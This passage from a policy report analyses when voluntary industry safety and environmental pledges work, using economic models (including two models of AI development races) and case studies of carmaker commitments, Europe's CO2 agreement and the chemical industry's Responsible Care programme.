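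There is some evidence that threats work this way. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* reports that firms released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation was greater. It uses membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. This measure is imperfect because members may also put pressure on firms as customers, employees or neighbours.

### Where the standard lands

The condition gives the most a firm will accept, but the regulator may settle for much less. Passing a law takes staff, evidence and political effort, and the attempt may fail. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, show that both sides therefore prefer a range of deals to a fight over legislation.

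Suppose each unit of safety is worth 20 to society and *q* units cost the firm *q*². The best level for society is 10 units, which costs the firm 100. The regulator can try to require that level by law, with a 0.6 chance of success, but trying costs the regulator 10. The firm gets no private gains from safety.

The firm expects to pay 60 if it refuses a deal, so it will accept a standard of up to 7.7 units. The regulator expects a net benefit of 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from trying to legislate. A standard of 2.9 units would give society the same benefit with certainty, so both would accept any standard between 2.9 and 7.7 units.

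Where the standard falls in this range depends on bargaining power. The standard costs the firm about 9 if the firm has all the power and 60 if the regulator does. If they have equal power, the usual bargaining formula gives a standard of 5.3 units, which costs the firm 28. A firm with enough bargaining power can therefore get a weak voluntary standard even when the threat behind it is strong.

Firms can also improve their position by acting early. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, a firm that makes some improvements before negotiations leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law, so the regulator puts less effort into passing one and the threat weakens. A firm facing a tough negotiator will do this to get an easier deal, and society ends up with less safety than if the firm had waited. If the regulator cannot make voluntary deals, early action benefits society because it leaves some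 protection in place if the law fails.

These results depend on Fleckinger and Glachant's assumption that the regulator's effort makes a law more likely. When they assume instead that the effort only changes how strict the law is, early action makes no difference to society.

### Keeping the promise after signing

Signing is cheap if a firm can break its promise later. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumes that the regulator's only punishment is to go back and seek the law it had agreed not to pursue. That takes time, and a firm cares less about a cost it will face later. It keeps its promise only if

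*V* ≤ *d*(*L* + *x*)

where *x* is what the firm would spend on lobbying to soften the law and *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to future costs. If the law costs 100, lobbying costs 10 and *d* is 0.7, the firm will keep a promise that costs up to 77. It may still sign a more expensive one, with no intention of complying, just to delay the law.

Lobbying weakens the law. This makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison, but a weaker law is also a weaker punishment for breaking the agreement. Glachant finds that agreements do better than legislation when legislators resist lobbying and the firm is patient, or when legislators are easily swayed and the firm is impatient. Legislation does better in the other two cases.

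The firm also has to consider whether anyone will notice a breach. Leaving aside the delay, let *m* be the chance that a breach becomes public, and *F* any further penalty, such as expulsion from a trade association. If an undetected breach costs the firm nothing, it keeps its promise when

*V* ≤ *m*(*pL* + *G* + *F*)

The firm in the earlier example faces a 60 percent chance of a law that would cost it 100 and has private gains of 20, so it has an expected 80 at stake. If it promises to meet a standard costing 70, with a 50 percent chance of exposure and no further penalty for cheating, the expected cost of breaking the promise is 40. That is less than the cost of complying, so the firm signs and cheats. If each company has to report its results by name and someone checks them, the chance of exposure might rise to 90 percent. The expected cost of cheating would then be 72, and the firm would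 comply.

But if the probability of a later law falls to 0.1, the firm loses only 27 by cheating, even with good reporting. An added penalty of about 48 would be needed to keep the firm to its promise. Reporting is therefore not much use when exposure has no consequences.

A firm that has put off redesigning its products can save nearly all the money by backing out, but it gains little by doing so once it has done the work and spent most of the money. Interim targets make firms commit money while they still face the threat of regulation. Governments can also discourage early investment. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* argues that firms are unlikely to act if they think later rule changes could destroy the benefit.

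### Letting other firms do the work

When a law would apply to a whole industry, every firm benefits from preventing it, including firms that do nothing to help. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates the problem with two identical firms. Each normally emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100, and cutting *k* units reduces its profit by *k*² dollars. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms don't meet that target voluntarily.

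Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units and pay $32 on the remaining 8, leaving it with $64. Under a voluntary agreement, each firm cuts 2 units if both join, but a firm that joins alone must cut all 4. The table lists firm A's profit first, then firm B's.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| A stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

A does better by staying out if B joins. If B stays out, A does better by joining, because it ends up with $84 instead of the $64 it would have under the tax. In the stable result, one firm therefore makes all the cuts and the other makes none. This meets the target, but at a total cost of $16 instead of $8, because each further cut is more expensive than the last.

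With more firms, the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members still do better than they would under the tax. If twenty firms had the same costs and the regulator wanted the same average cut, seven firms would make all the cuts and the other thirteen would make none. None of the seven would leave, because the remaining six would find the agreement too expensive and the regulator would impose the tax.

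The agreement is stable only if firms know exactly how many members it needs and are sure that the tax will come if it fails. The model also assumes that all firms are alike and that voluntary action brings no sales or goodwill. Even then, the agreement may never start. In the twenty-firm case, no firm could meet the target alone, so if each expects the others to stay out, none will join.

The result changes if the threat is a rule requiring the same cut from every firm rather than a tax. A member then has no tax saving to cover the cost of another firm's share of the cuts. Dawson and Segerson find that only full membership is stable in this case, though the industry gains nothing by acting voluntarily.

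When nearly every firm joins a pledge, members can pass more of the cost on to customers because no large rival is selling a cheaper, less safe product. Any firm that refuses to join is also easy to identify. It also helps to set a target for each firm and report each firm's results by name, because an industry total can hide which members contributed nothing.

But including every firm in an agreement can weaken its standard. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) finds that when several firms negotiate with a regulator, the firm that bargains hardest over environmental controls essentially determines the outcome.

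### Shared reputations and weak schemes

Some industries make promises mainly to protect their reputation. The public often cannot tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so an accident at one plant damages every company's reputation. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Jennifer Nash, writing about trade associations, notes that environmental codes have emerged in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

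A shared reputation gives firms a reason to restrain one another, but it also rewards free riders. A careless firm may benefit even more than a careful one from joining a respected scheme. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme's terms attract the members its organizers least want.

Suppose membership is worth 10 to any firm because the public trusts members more. A careful firm would spend 2 to meet the standard. A careless firm would have to spend 25, but if nobody checks, it can sign up for 1 and change nothing. The careless firm then gains 9 by joining, and the careful firm gains 8. As the public learns that members are no safer than other firms, membership loses its value. The careful firm leaves once the value drops below 2, while the careless firm stays until it drops below 1.

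Now suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats, and each one loses 40 through expulsion and bad publicity. Cheating costs 20 on average, so a careless firm no longer gains by joining and ignoring the standard, while a careful firm still gains 8. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme at first had neither effective outside inspection nor a way to punish members, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

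Sanctions solve only part of the problem. In this example, the careless firm would rather stay out than spend 25 to gain 10, so a strict scheme protects its reputation but does not improve the firm that most needs to change. Something else has to discourage firms from staying out. Bryden (2012), reviewing research on voluntary agreements, found that some of the most effective were the less voluntary ones, with substantial disincentives for staying out and penalties for members that did not comply.

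### When safety costs time

In these models, safety costs a firm money. In a race, it also slows the firm down, and whoever finishes second may lose most of the prize. This problem is the subject of two models of competition to build powerful AI.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first such system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

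A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *se*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier by *ε*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

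*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the team takes full precautions. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams, they are more hostile, or skill matters less relative to risk-taking (a lower *μ*).

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, calculated from their formulas.

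| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in these examples, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut precautions. But when both skill and enmity matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

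This complicates the case for openness, because publishing how close each company is to a breakthrough could intensify a race. The model does not show that reporting on safety precautions is harmful, since it covers only knowledge of capabilities, and such reporting would not intensify a race in the same way.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues also leaves out promises, regulators and punishment. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the losers get no share of the market. They suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow, but they do not model what would make teams keep such an agreement.

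### Promises in a race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to a model in which two developers at a time race for a large prize over many rounds. A safe developer pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *k*, but with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

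If the prize is much larger than the gains along the way, there are three possibilities:

- When *r* is below 1 − 1/*k*, unsafe development is better for the pair as well as for each developer, because the prize arrives sooner.
- When *r* is between 1 − 1/*k* and 1 − 1/(3*k*), the pair would do better if both were safe, but competition pushes each of them to be unsafe.
- When *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*k*), the risk is high enough that developers choose safety anyway.

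If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, a commitment could help in the middle range, where the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies are earning more. Before each race, the two developers competing can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer can refuse and take risks openly without being punished. If one accepts and then breaks the agreement, the other can slow it down but loses some of its own speed by doing so.

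When risk is low, most developers take risks openly. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most common strategy is to commit, keep the promise and punish those who break theirs. Developers using this strategy also act unsafely towards anyone who refuses to commit, so refusing brings no advantage. At higher levels of risk, most developers act safely without any agreement.

Punishment works well only when it slows the cheat much more than the punisher. It works best when the punisher loses 0.3 units of speed and the cheat loses 1. When both lose 1, some developers who promise safety and then cheat can survive. Han and colleagues get similar results when an outside institution punishes cheats, though a weaker penalty produces less safety in the middle range.

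Punishing all unsafe behaviour, whether or not the developer made a promise, suppresses risk-taking even where it would benefit both developers, and a regulator may not know the true risk early enough to adjust. Letting developers openly refuse to make a promise avoids this problem.

However, the case for letting developers opt out depends on who is harmed in a disaster. In the model, an unsafe developer loses only its own winnings and nobody outside the race is hurt, so unsafe development can count as socially beneficial even with a 30 percent risk of disaster. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by nine times the value of the prize, the highest acceptable risk by the same calculation would be about 3 percent instead of 33.

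The commitments in the model are also much stronger than an ordinary pledge. Each developer knows whether the other has committed, detects cheating and can punish it. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts for this. Their results support enforceable agreements that companies enter voluntarily, but offer little support for promises that a company can break without consequence.

### What the theory explains about automatic braking

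The braking pledge fits the threat model fairly well. Carmakers faced a possible rule and could gain from better ratings. The pledge required little, so it probably cost most of them much less than they would have paid to avoid a rule. NHTSA expected a rule to be slow and contested, so it had reason to accept a weak standard. The group's decision to start from the latest date any carmaker offered also fits Manzini's finding about the hardest bargainer.

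The threat of a binding rule cannot alone explain why companies kept the promise. That threat was weakest between NHTSA's refusal in January 2017 and Congress's order in November 2021, yet ten of the twenty companies first passed 95 percent in that period. Ratings, customers and falling costs better explain why those ten kept the promise. Fiat Chrysler and General Motors moved slowly until the threat returned and the deadline approached, so they seem to have been waiting to see whether they would have to comply.

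Free riding was a smaller problem than in Dawson and Segerson's example. Each carmaker had its own target, so no company had to make up for another's shortfall. Signatories sold nearly all new cars, and the yearly reports named those that were behind. Carmakers were not in a real race either, because a company that spends a few more months on its brakes may lose some sales but not the whole market.

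The theory also helps explain why the pledge never became stricter. Carmakers had little to gain privately from pedestrian braking, and once NHTSA had declined to regulate, they had no threat of binding rules to head off by promising more. This is close to Fleckinger and Glachant's result that early action weakens the threat.

### Conditions for success and for stalling

Firms may keep a promise even when some conditions are unfavourable. Large private gains can make up for a weak threat, as they seem to have done for many carmakers. But firms may also keep a promise because it requires very little, so the strength of the standard has to be assessed separately.

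| | A useful promise is likely to hold when | It is likely to stall when |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of a law | It stays credible until firms have met the target | It fades once firms have signed |
| Private gains | Buyers, insurers or ratings reward the safer product | Most of the benefit goes to strangers |
| Cost | It is modest, and firms must spend early | It is high, and firms can put it off |
| Reporting | Outsiders check each firm's results and publish them by name | Firms report only totals, or nobody checks |
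| Sanctions | A breach costs more than compliance | Exposure has no consequences |
| Membership | Nearly all competitors join | A large rival can profit by staying out |
| Standard | It is clear, demanding and rises with the technology | The most reluctant firm sets it, and it never changes |
| Competition | Taking extra time costs a firm little | The first to market takes most of the gains |

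## Other voluntary schemes in the car industry

The companies that signed the braking pledge have also made other promises, on quite different terms. In the United States, they made a commitment on side crashes in 2003, agreed safety principles in 2016 and pledged in 2019 to remind drivers about children in the back seat. In Europe, many of the same companies promised in 1998 to cut their cars' carbon dioxide emissions. The European agreement concerned the climate rather than safety, but it is an example of a whole industry sharing one target.

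### The 2003 commitment on side crashes

When a pickup or SUV hits the side of a car, its high front end can strike the heads of the people inside. In December 2003 IIHS and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, then the industry's main trade group, announced a commitment to reduce this danger. (Another part of it dealt with head-on crashes between cars and light trucks.)

The companies promised that at least half of their vehicles would meet new side-impact criteria by September 1, 2007, and all of them by September 1, 2009. They planned to do this mainly through better head protection. IIHS had just found that side airbags with head protection cut deaths by about 45 percent among drivers of cars struck on the driver's side (The Auto Channel, 2003).

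The announcement gave the halfway mark as a share of all the participants' vehicles, so a company could perhaps have relied on its rivals to reach it. That was not possible in 2009, because the 100 percent target required every vehicle from every participant to comply.

Five days before the final deadline, the industry announced that every participating company would meet it, according to The Auto Channel's *Automakers Achieve Enhanced Safety with Voluntary Commitment's September 1st Milestone* (2009). This was the industry's own account, and it covered only "applicable" vehicles. As a rough check, Edmunds' *New side impact requirements will change the cars we buy* reports that about three-quarters of model year 2009 vehicles had standard side airbags. The two accounts could both be right, but only if the industry added side airbags to many vehicles close to the deadline, around the start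 of the next model year, or left many vehicles out of the commitment.

NHTSA proposed a stricter side-impact rule in May 2004, less than six months after the announcement, without waiting to see whether the companies would keep their commitment. In 2005 Congress ordered the agency to finish the rule by July 2008, and the agency adopted it in 2007. NHTSA wrote that the rule "builds on the same technologies" as the voluntary commitment and takes them further.

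The commitment covered only head injuries to the driver. The rule also covered the front passenger and injuries to the chest and abdomen, and it added a test in which the car hits a pole sideways. NHTSA (2007) set a four-year phase-in beginning on September 1, 2009, which was also the commitment's final deadline. Carmakers later got the start and end of the phase-in each delayed by a year.

Mashaw and Harfst doubt that the rule achieved much. They note that 38 percent of passenger cars already had side airbags protecting the chest and abdomen in 2002, and they find it hard to imagine companies protecting only the driver when passengers could sue. NHTSA put the rule's benefits at $736 million to $1.058 billion a year and its costs at $401 million to $1.051 billion. If carmakers would have fitted the airbags anyway, both estimates are too high.

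The same doubt applies to the commitment. An IIHS vice president told Edmunds that carmakers were by then competing to fit these devices, so some of the progress would have come without it. Still, the commitment gave slower companies a deadline several years before the rule applied in full.

The side-impact commitment also shows that a pledge need not delay regulation, since NHTSA used the industry's plans as a starting point for a rule. After the braking pledge, the agency instead used the industry's plans as a reason not to begin one. Basing a rule on the industry's plans still has a drawback, because it lets the industry choose which technologies the regulator will eventually require.

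### The Proactive Safety Principles of 2016

On January 15, 2016, while NHTSA was still negotiating the braking pledge, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx announced an agreement with 18 carmakers on "proactive safety principles". It followed scandals in which companies had failed to act on deadly defects, including those in General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags.

The carmakers agreed to look for safety problems earlier, more carefully analyse the warning data they send to NHTSA, get more owners to bring in recalled cars, and work together on cybersecurity. They also agreed to study the aviation industry's anonymous reporting system as a possible model. Announcing the agreement, Foxx said that real safety meant finding defects before they hurt anyone, rather than punishing companies afterwards, as Autoblog's *Former NHTSA Administrator* reported. Joan Claybrook, who had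 petitioned NHTSA for a braking rule that same week, called the principles "toothless" and said nothing stopped companies from ignoring them.

Claybrook's point about enforcement applied equally to the braking pledge. More importantly, the principles had no target. The braking pledge specified a test, a percentage and a date, so outsiders could tell that General Motors was behind. Outsiders had no similar way to judge whether a company had kept a promise to be more proactive.

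At least one of the principles could have included a numerical target. Carmakers already file quarterly reports with NHTSA on how many recalled vehicles they have repaired, so they could have promised to reach a specific repair rate by a specific year. A target for spotting defects early would have been much harder to set, because a company that reports more problems may have worse cars or may just be looking harder.

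The principles did have some effect. The industry's group for sharing cybersecurity information published best practices in July 2016. The idea of borrowing from aviation seems to have led to PARTS, a data-sharing partnership that began in 2018 and produced the largest studies of AEB. MITRE runs both PARTS and a similar programme for airlines. But PARTS has mainly measured how well driver assistance works, whereas Foxx wanted to catch defects.

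Safety advocates had warned that companies might forget the agreement once a new administration took office a year later. It is hard to say whether they did. The principles had no target or yearly count for each company, so companies could gradually stop acting on them without breaking them.

### The 2019 pledge on rear-seat reminders

From 1998 to 2024, an average of 37 children a year died of heatstroke in parked cars, usually because a parent or carer had forgotten they were there. In September 2019, with a bill on the problem before Congress, the industry's two trade associations announced that their members would fit rear-seat reminders to nearly all new vehicles by model year 2025.

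The members of the two associations made 98 percent of the vehicles sold in the United States, according to Kids and Car Safety's *Carmakers agree to add rear seat reminders to prevent deaths*. Tesla, which belonged to neither association, did not join. The industry argued that a pledge would be faster than regulation, which it said took four to eight years, according to CBS News' *Carmakers to add alerts to prevent child heatstroke deaths*.

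*Leading Automakers' Commitment to Implement Rear Seat Reminder Systems* (Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Association of Global Automakers, 2019) takes much of its text from the braking pledge. It has the same threshold of 95 percent of each company's vehicles, the same exemptions for emergency vehicles and models due for redesign, and the same permission to stop reporting after reaching the target. Companies were to publish annual reports from 2022.

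The rear-seat reminder pledge also has a new exit clause, which lets a company withdraw if any authority adopts a final rule on the reminders that differs from the pledge. The company does not have to wait until the rule applies, so it could in theory drop the reminders for the years between the rule's adoption and the date it applies.

The pledge has no equivalent of the braking test. If a system "infers, or otherwise determines" that someone may be in the back, it must give a sound and a visual alert after the driver turns off the engine. Most carmakers could satisfy this with door logic, software that records whether anyone opened a rear door before the trip and, if so, reminds the driver at the end to check the back seat.

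Door logic is cheap because it needs no sensor that can recognise a child, but this also means it cannot tell a baby from a bag of shopping. Drivers who get the alert after every trip to the supermarket may learn to ignore it. Door logic also does not help a child who climbs into a parked car alone. Kids and Car Safety's *2026 Child Hot Car Deaths* (2026) lists 26 deaths for the year to November 7, and at least two of them happened this way.

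### What the reminders achieved

The companies have probably done roughly what they promised, though the evidence is thinner than for automatic braking. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers* (2024) counted 263 models with reminders, 22 percent more than in 2023 and five times as many as in 2019. Butso's *The technology to prevent hot car deaths exists. Why isn’t it standard?* (2026) reported that the group called the technology "ubiquitous" in August 2026.

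A count of models does not show what share of vehicles have the reminder. The group's full list, in Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers*, gives no percentages for any company and sometimes counts versions of one car separately. It is meant to cover standard equipment, but according to a footnote, the reminder comes with optional equipment on some Ford models, including the Transit van. The list includes no models from Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche or Volvo, all of which had signed. They were not late, because the list covers the year before the deadline, but a yearly table of company percentages like the one for automatic braking would have shown their progress.

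The available evidence doesn't show whether the reminders save lives. Kids and Car Safety, an advocacy group, told Butso that it had documented 15 deaths in cars with door logic. These cases show that a reminder can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many parents went back for a child after hearing one. NHTSA recorded 53 deaths nationwide in 2018 and 29 in 2023, but this doesn't show that the reminders worked, because the numbers are small and vary a lot from year to year, and most cars on the road are too old to have the feature.

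Better technology exists. Hyundai introduced an ultrasonic sensor in 2018 that detects movement in the back seat, though it can't tell what is moving. Radar sensors, which Genesis first fitted in 2022, can pick up a child's breathing under a blanket. Several other companies now sell them on some models, often at a premium.

The pledge gave companies no reason to move from reminders to detection. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry agrees to put rear seat reminder systems* noted when the pledge was made that it set no specific performance requirements. A company that uses only a door switch meets the pledge in full, as does one that puts radar in every car.

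### The missing rule on rear seats

In November 2021, Congress told the Department of Transportation to require rear-seat alerts within two years, in the same law that mandated the AEB standard. The U.S. Code's *Child safety* section calls for a system that alerts the driver to check the back seats. According to PolicyRisk's *Child safety*, the alert must include a clear sound and a visual warning when the driver turns off the vehicle. This is close to what carmakers had already pledged. A policy analyst at Consumer Reports told Butso that NHTSA could choose door logic as the standard.

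The deadline passed in November 2023 without a rule. NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) explained that no technology was yet effective enough for a standard that would "demonstrably save lives" and give repeatable results. The agency hoped to publish a proposal in 2025, but by that November it was planning only an advance notice, in which an agency asks for comments before drafting a proposal. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Pediatric Vehicular Heatstroke* (2026), a summary of the agency's presentation, the notice would ask about requiring systems that detect occupants. There was still no rule in August 2026.

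Advocates say NHTSA has used the pledge as an excuse to stall. The agency's test results are a better defence of the delay. Radar systems detected children inconsistently, depending on the vehicle and the seat, and in preliminary tests Genesis and Toyota cars both failed to alert the driver to a child dummy. But weak detection technology doesn't fully explain the missed deadline, because Congress had asked only for an alert. NHTSA could have required door logic quickly and returned to detection later. It may have thought such a rule would save too few lives to be worth making, a judgement that would also count against the pledge.

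The delay cannot be blamed on the pledge alone, since by December 2024 NHTSA had completed only four of the eleven rulemakings that the 2021 law ordered. The industry was right that its pledge would be faster than a rule, but the pledge produced a chime that does not check for a child.

### Europe's carbon dioxide agreement

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average emissions of their new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter below the 1995 average of 186 grams. Its members included BMW, Fiat, Ford, General Motors, Renault and Volkswagen. Japanese and Korean carmakers later made the same promise for 2009. The Commission accepted these promises instead of proposing a law, and said it would consider legislation if the carmakers failed to keep them.

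European governments collected emissions figures from car registrations, so the result did not depend on the industry's own claims. The table gives the European Environment Agency's averages for all new cars, in grams per kilometre. The later figures cover more countries because the EU expanded.

| Under the agreement | Average | After the regulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | 2009 | 146 |
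| 2000 | 172 | 2010 | 140 |
| 2001 | 170 | 2011 | 136 |
| 2002 | 167 | 2012 | 132 |
| 2003 | 166 | 2013 | 127 |
| 2004 | 163 | 2014 | 123 |
| 2005 | 162 | 2015 | 120 |
| 2006 | 161 | 2016 | 118 |
| 2007 | 159 | 2017 | 119 |
| 2008 | 154 | 2018 | 121 |

ACEA met its own interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. To reach 140 by 2008, the average then had to fall by about 5 grams a year. It fell by less than 2 grams a year over the next three years, and in 2008 it was still 14 grams above the target.

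The target was a commitment by ACEA, an association that does not make cars itself, and ACEA never published how its members would divide the work. A company with 20 percent of sales that cut its own average by 10 grams would pay for the whole improvement but lower the industry's average by only 2 grams. A company with 2 percent of sales that stayed 14 grams above the target would raise the industry's average by less than 0.3 grams. The shared target therefore encouraged free riding, and when the industry missed it, no company had broken a promise of its own.

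The official monitoring reports gave averages for each association, not for each company. In 2006, two years before the deadline, the campaign group Transport & Environment published its own ranking and found that about three-quarters of twenty major brands were improving too slowly. Some, including Fiat and Citroën, were well ahead of the rest.

Companies also had less reason to cut emissions than to fit airbags or automatic brakes. Large, powerful cars were profitable and popular, and buyers gain little from lower emissions apart from savings on fuel.

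### The European regulation of 2009

In early 2007 the Commission concluded that the industry would miss its target, and announced that it would legislate. The EU adopted Regulation 443/2009 in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target:

target = 130 + 0.0457 × (*M* − 1,372)

Here *M* is the average mass of the company's new cars in kilograms. A company whose cars averaged 1,600 kilograms had a target of about 140 grams. Companies could pool their results, but only by joining a named pool.

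A company that missed its target had to pay 5 euros per car for the first gram over, 15 for the second, 25 for the third and 95 for each further gram. If it sold a million cars and was 5 grams over, it owed 235 million euros. From 2019 the charge was 95 euros for every gram over, which would raise that bill to 475 million euros.

The average fell by 27 grams in the twelve years to 2007 and by 39 grams in the next eight. The industry passed 130 grams in 2013, two years before the target applied in full. Fuel prices, the recession and new taxes on high-emission cars contributed to the fall by pushing buyers towards smaller models around 2008, but the pattern after 2015 suggests that the regulation also mattered a great deal. With the existing target met and the next one not due until 2020, the average rose to 122 grams in 2019. It fell to about 108 in 2020, when a target of 95 grams began to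 apply.

These figures come from laboratory tests, and emissions on the road fell much less. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that real emissions were less than 10 percent above the official figures in 2001 and about 40 percent above them by the mid-2010s. On those estimates, real emissions fell by only about 9 percent between 2001 and 2015, while official emissions fell by 30 percent. The penalties gave companies a strong reason to do well in the test, and some of the cheapest ways to do that did little to reduce emissions in ordinary driving.

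### Which differences in design mattered

| Promise | Target | Reporting | Result | What government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side crashes, 2003 | All vehicles by September 2009 | Industry's own announcement | Met, according to the industry | NHTSA adopted a stricter rule in 2007 |
| Safety principles, 2016 | None | No agreed measure | Impossible to score | No matching rule |
| Rear-seat reminders, 2019 | 95 percent of each company's vehicles by model year 2025 | Company reports and a list of models | Probably met | Congress ordered a rule, which is overdue |
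| Carbon dioxide, 1998 | Industry average of 140 g/km by 2008 | Official averages by association | Missed by 14 g/km | EU set binding company targets |

The industry says it met both promises that set a target for every company. It missed the one with a shared target. This fits the theory of free riding, but cost is an equally good explanation. Door logic costs very little and buyers wanted side airbags, whereas cutting emissions meant expensive engineering and selling fewer large cars. No scheme combined a cheap improvement with a shared target, or an expensive improvement with voluntary company targets, so these cases can't show which explanation is right.

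The case for a measurable target is somewhat stronger. The safety principles and the braking pledge came from the same regulator and mostly the same companies within about two months, so a change in the political climate can't explain the difference between them. But their subjects differed, and counting cars with automatic braking is easier than measuring a company's attitude to defects.

A measurable target can still measure the wrong thing. Carmakers could fulfil the rear-seat pledge without detecting any children, and they met Europe's binding limits partly through laboratory results that their cars did not match on the road. Making the limits binding did not solve this problem, and the larger penalties may have made it worse.

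Europe comes closest to a before-and-after test, since the industry, the pollutant and the official measure stayed the same. The combination of company targets and fines worked better than a shared promise, at least on the official measure. But the 2009 regulation introduced both together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement voluntary company targets could have achieved without the fines.

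## Voluntary schemes in chemicals, nuclear power, food and online platforms

Nearly every carmaker joined the braking pledge, so there was no group of non-members to compare them with. Two American schemes to reduce chemical pollution are easier to judge. Many companies stayed out of both, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly figures on toxic releases from members and non-members since 1987. Economists have used this database, the Toxics Release Inventory, to compare the two groups.

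There is no such comparison for nuclear safety, salt in English food or disinformation on online platforms. But those schemes differ more in how closely a government backed them, and in two of the three that backing changed over time.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by creating Responsible Care and requiring all its members to take part.

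The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures companies should have, but not how much pollution to cut. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association had not expelled any company for falling short, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

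King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, to judge whether each company was cleaner or dirtier than expected. The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members.

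The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test could use only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox therefore warn against concluding that the programme did harm, but they are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members.

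They also raise the possibility that Responsible Care drew attention to the companies outside it. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before. If that attention led non-members to improve, comparing them with members would hide some of the programme's benefit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, political pressure over a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but should not directly affect pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Using such differences, they estimated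 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so this increase would cancel nearly four years of progress.

The estimate assumes that plants don't learn from one another. If the New Jersey plant found a cheaper way to cut pollution and the Louisiana plant copied it, the estimate would be wrong. The result was also different in an earlier version of the study. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covered 2,735 plants and found no average effect in most tests and a 7 to 9 percent increase in pollution in a few. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members cut pollution more than comparable non-members.

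The strongest evidence for the programme comes from the same two economists. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

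It makes sense that a programme without penalties would do more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions. Companies have their own reason to follow advice on preventing explosions, which wreck their plants and injure their workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people.

### What outside certification changed

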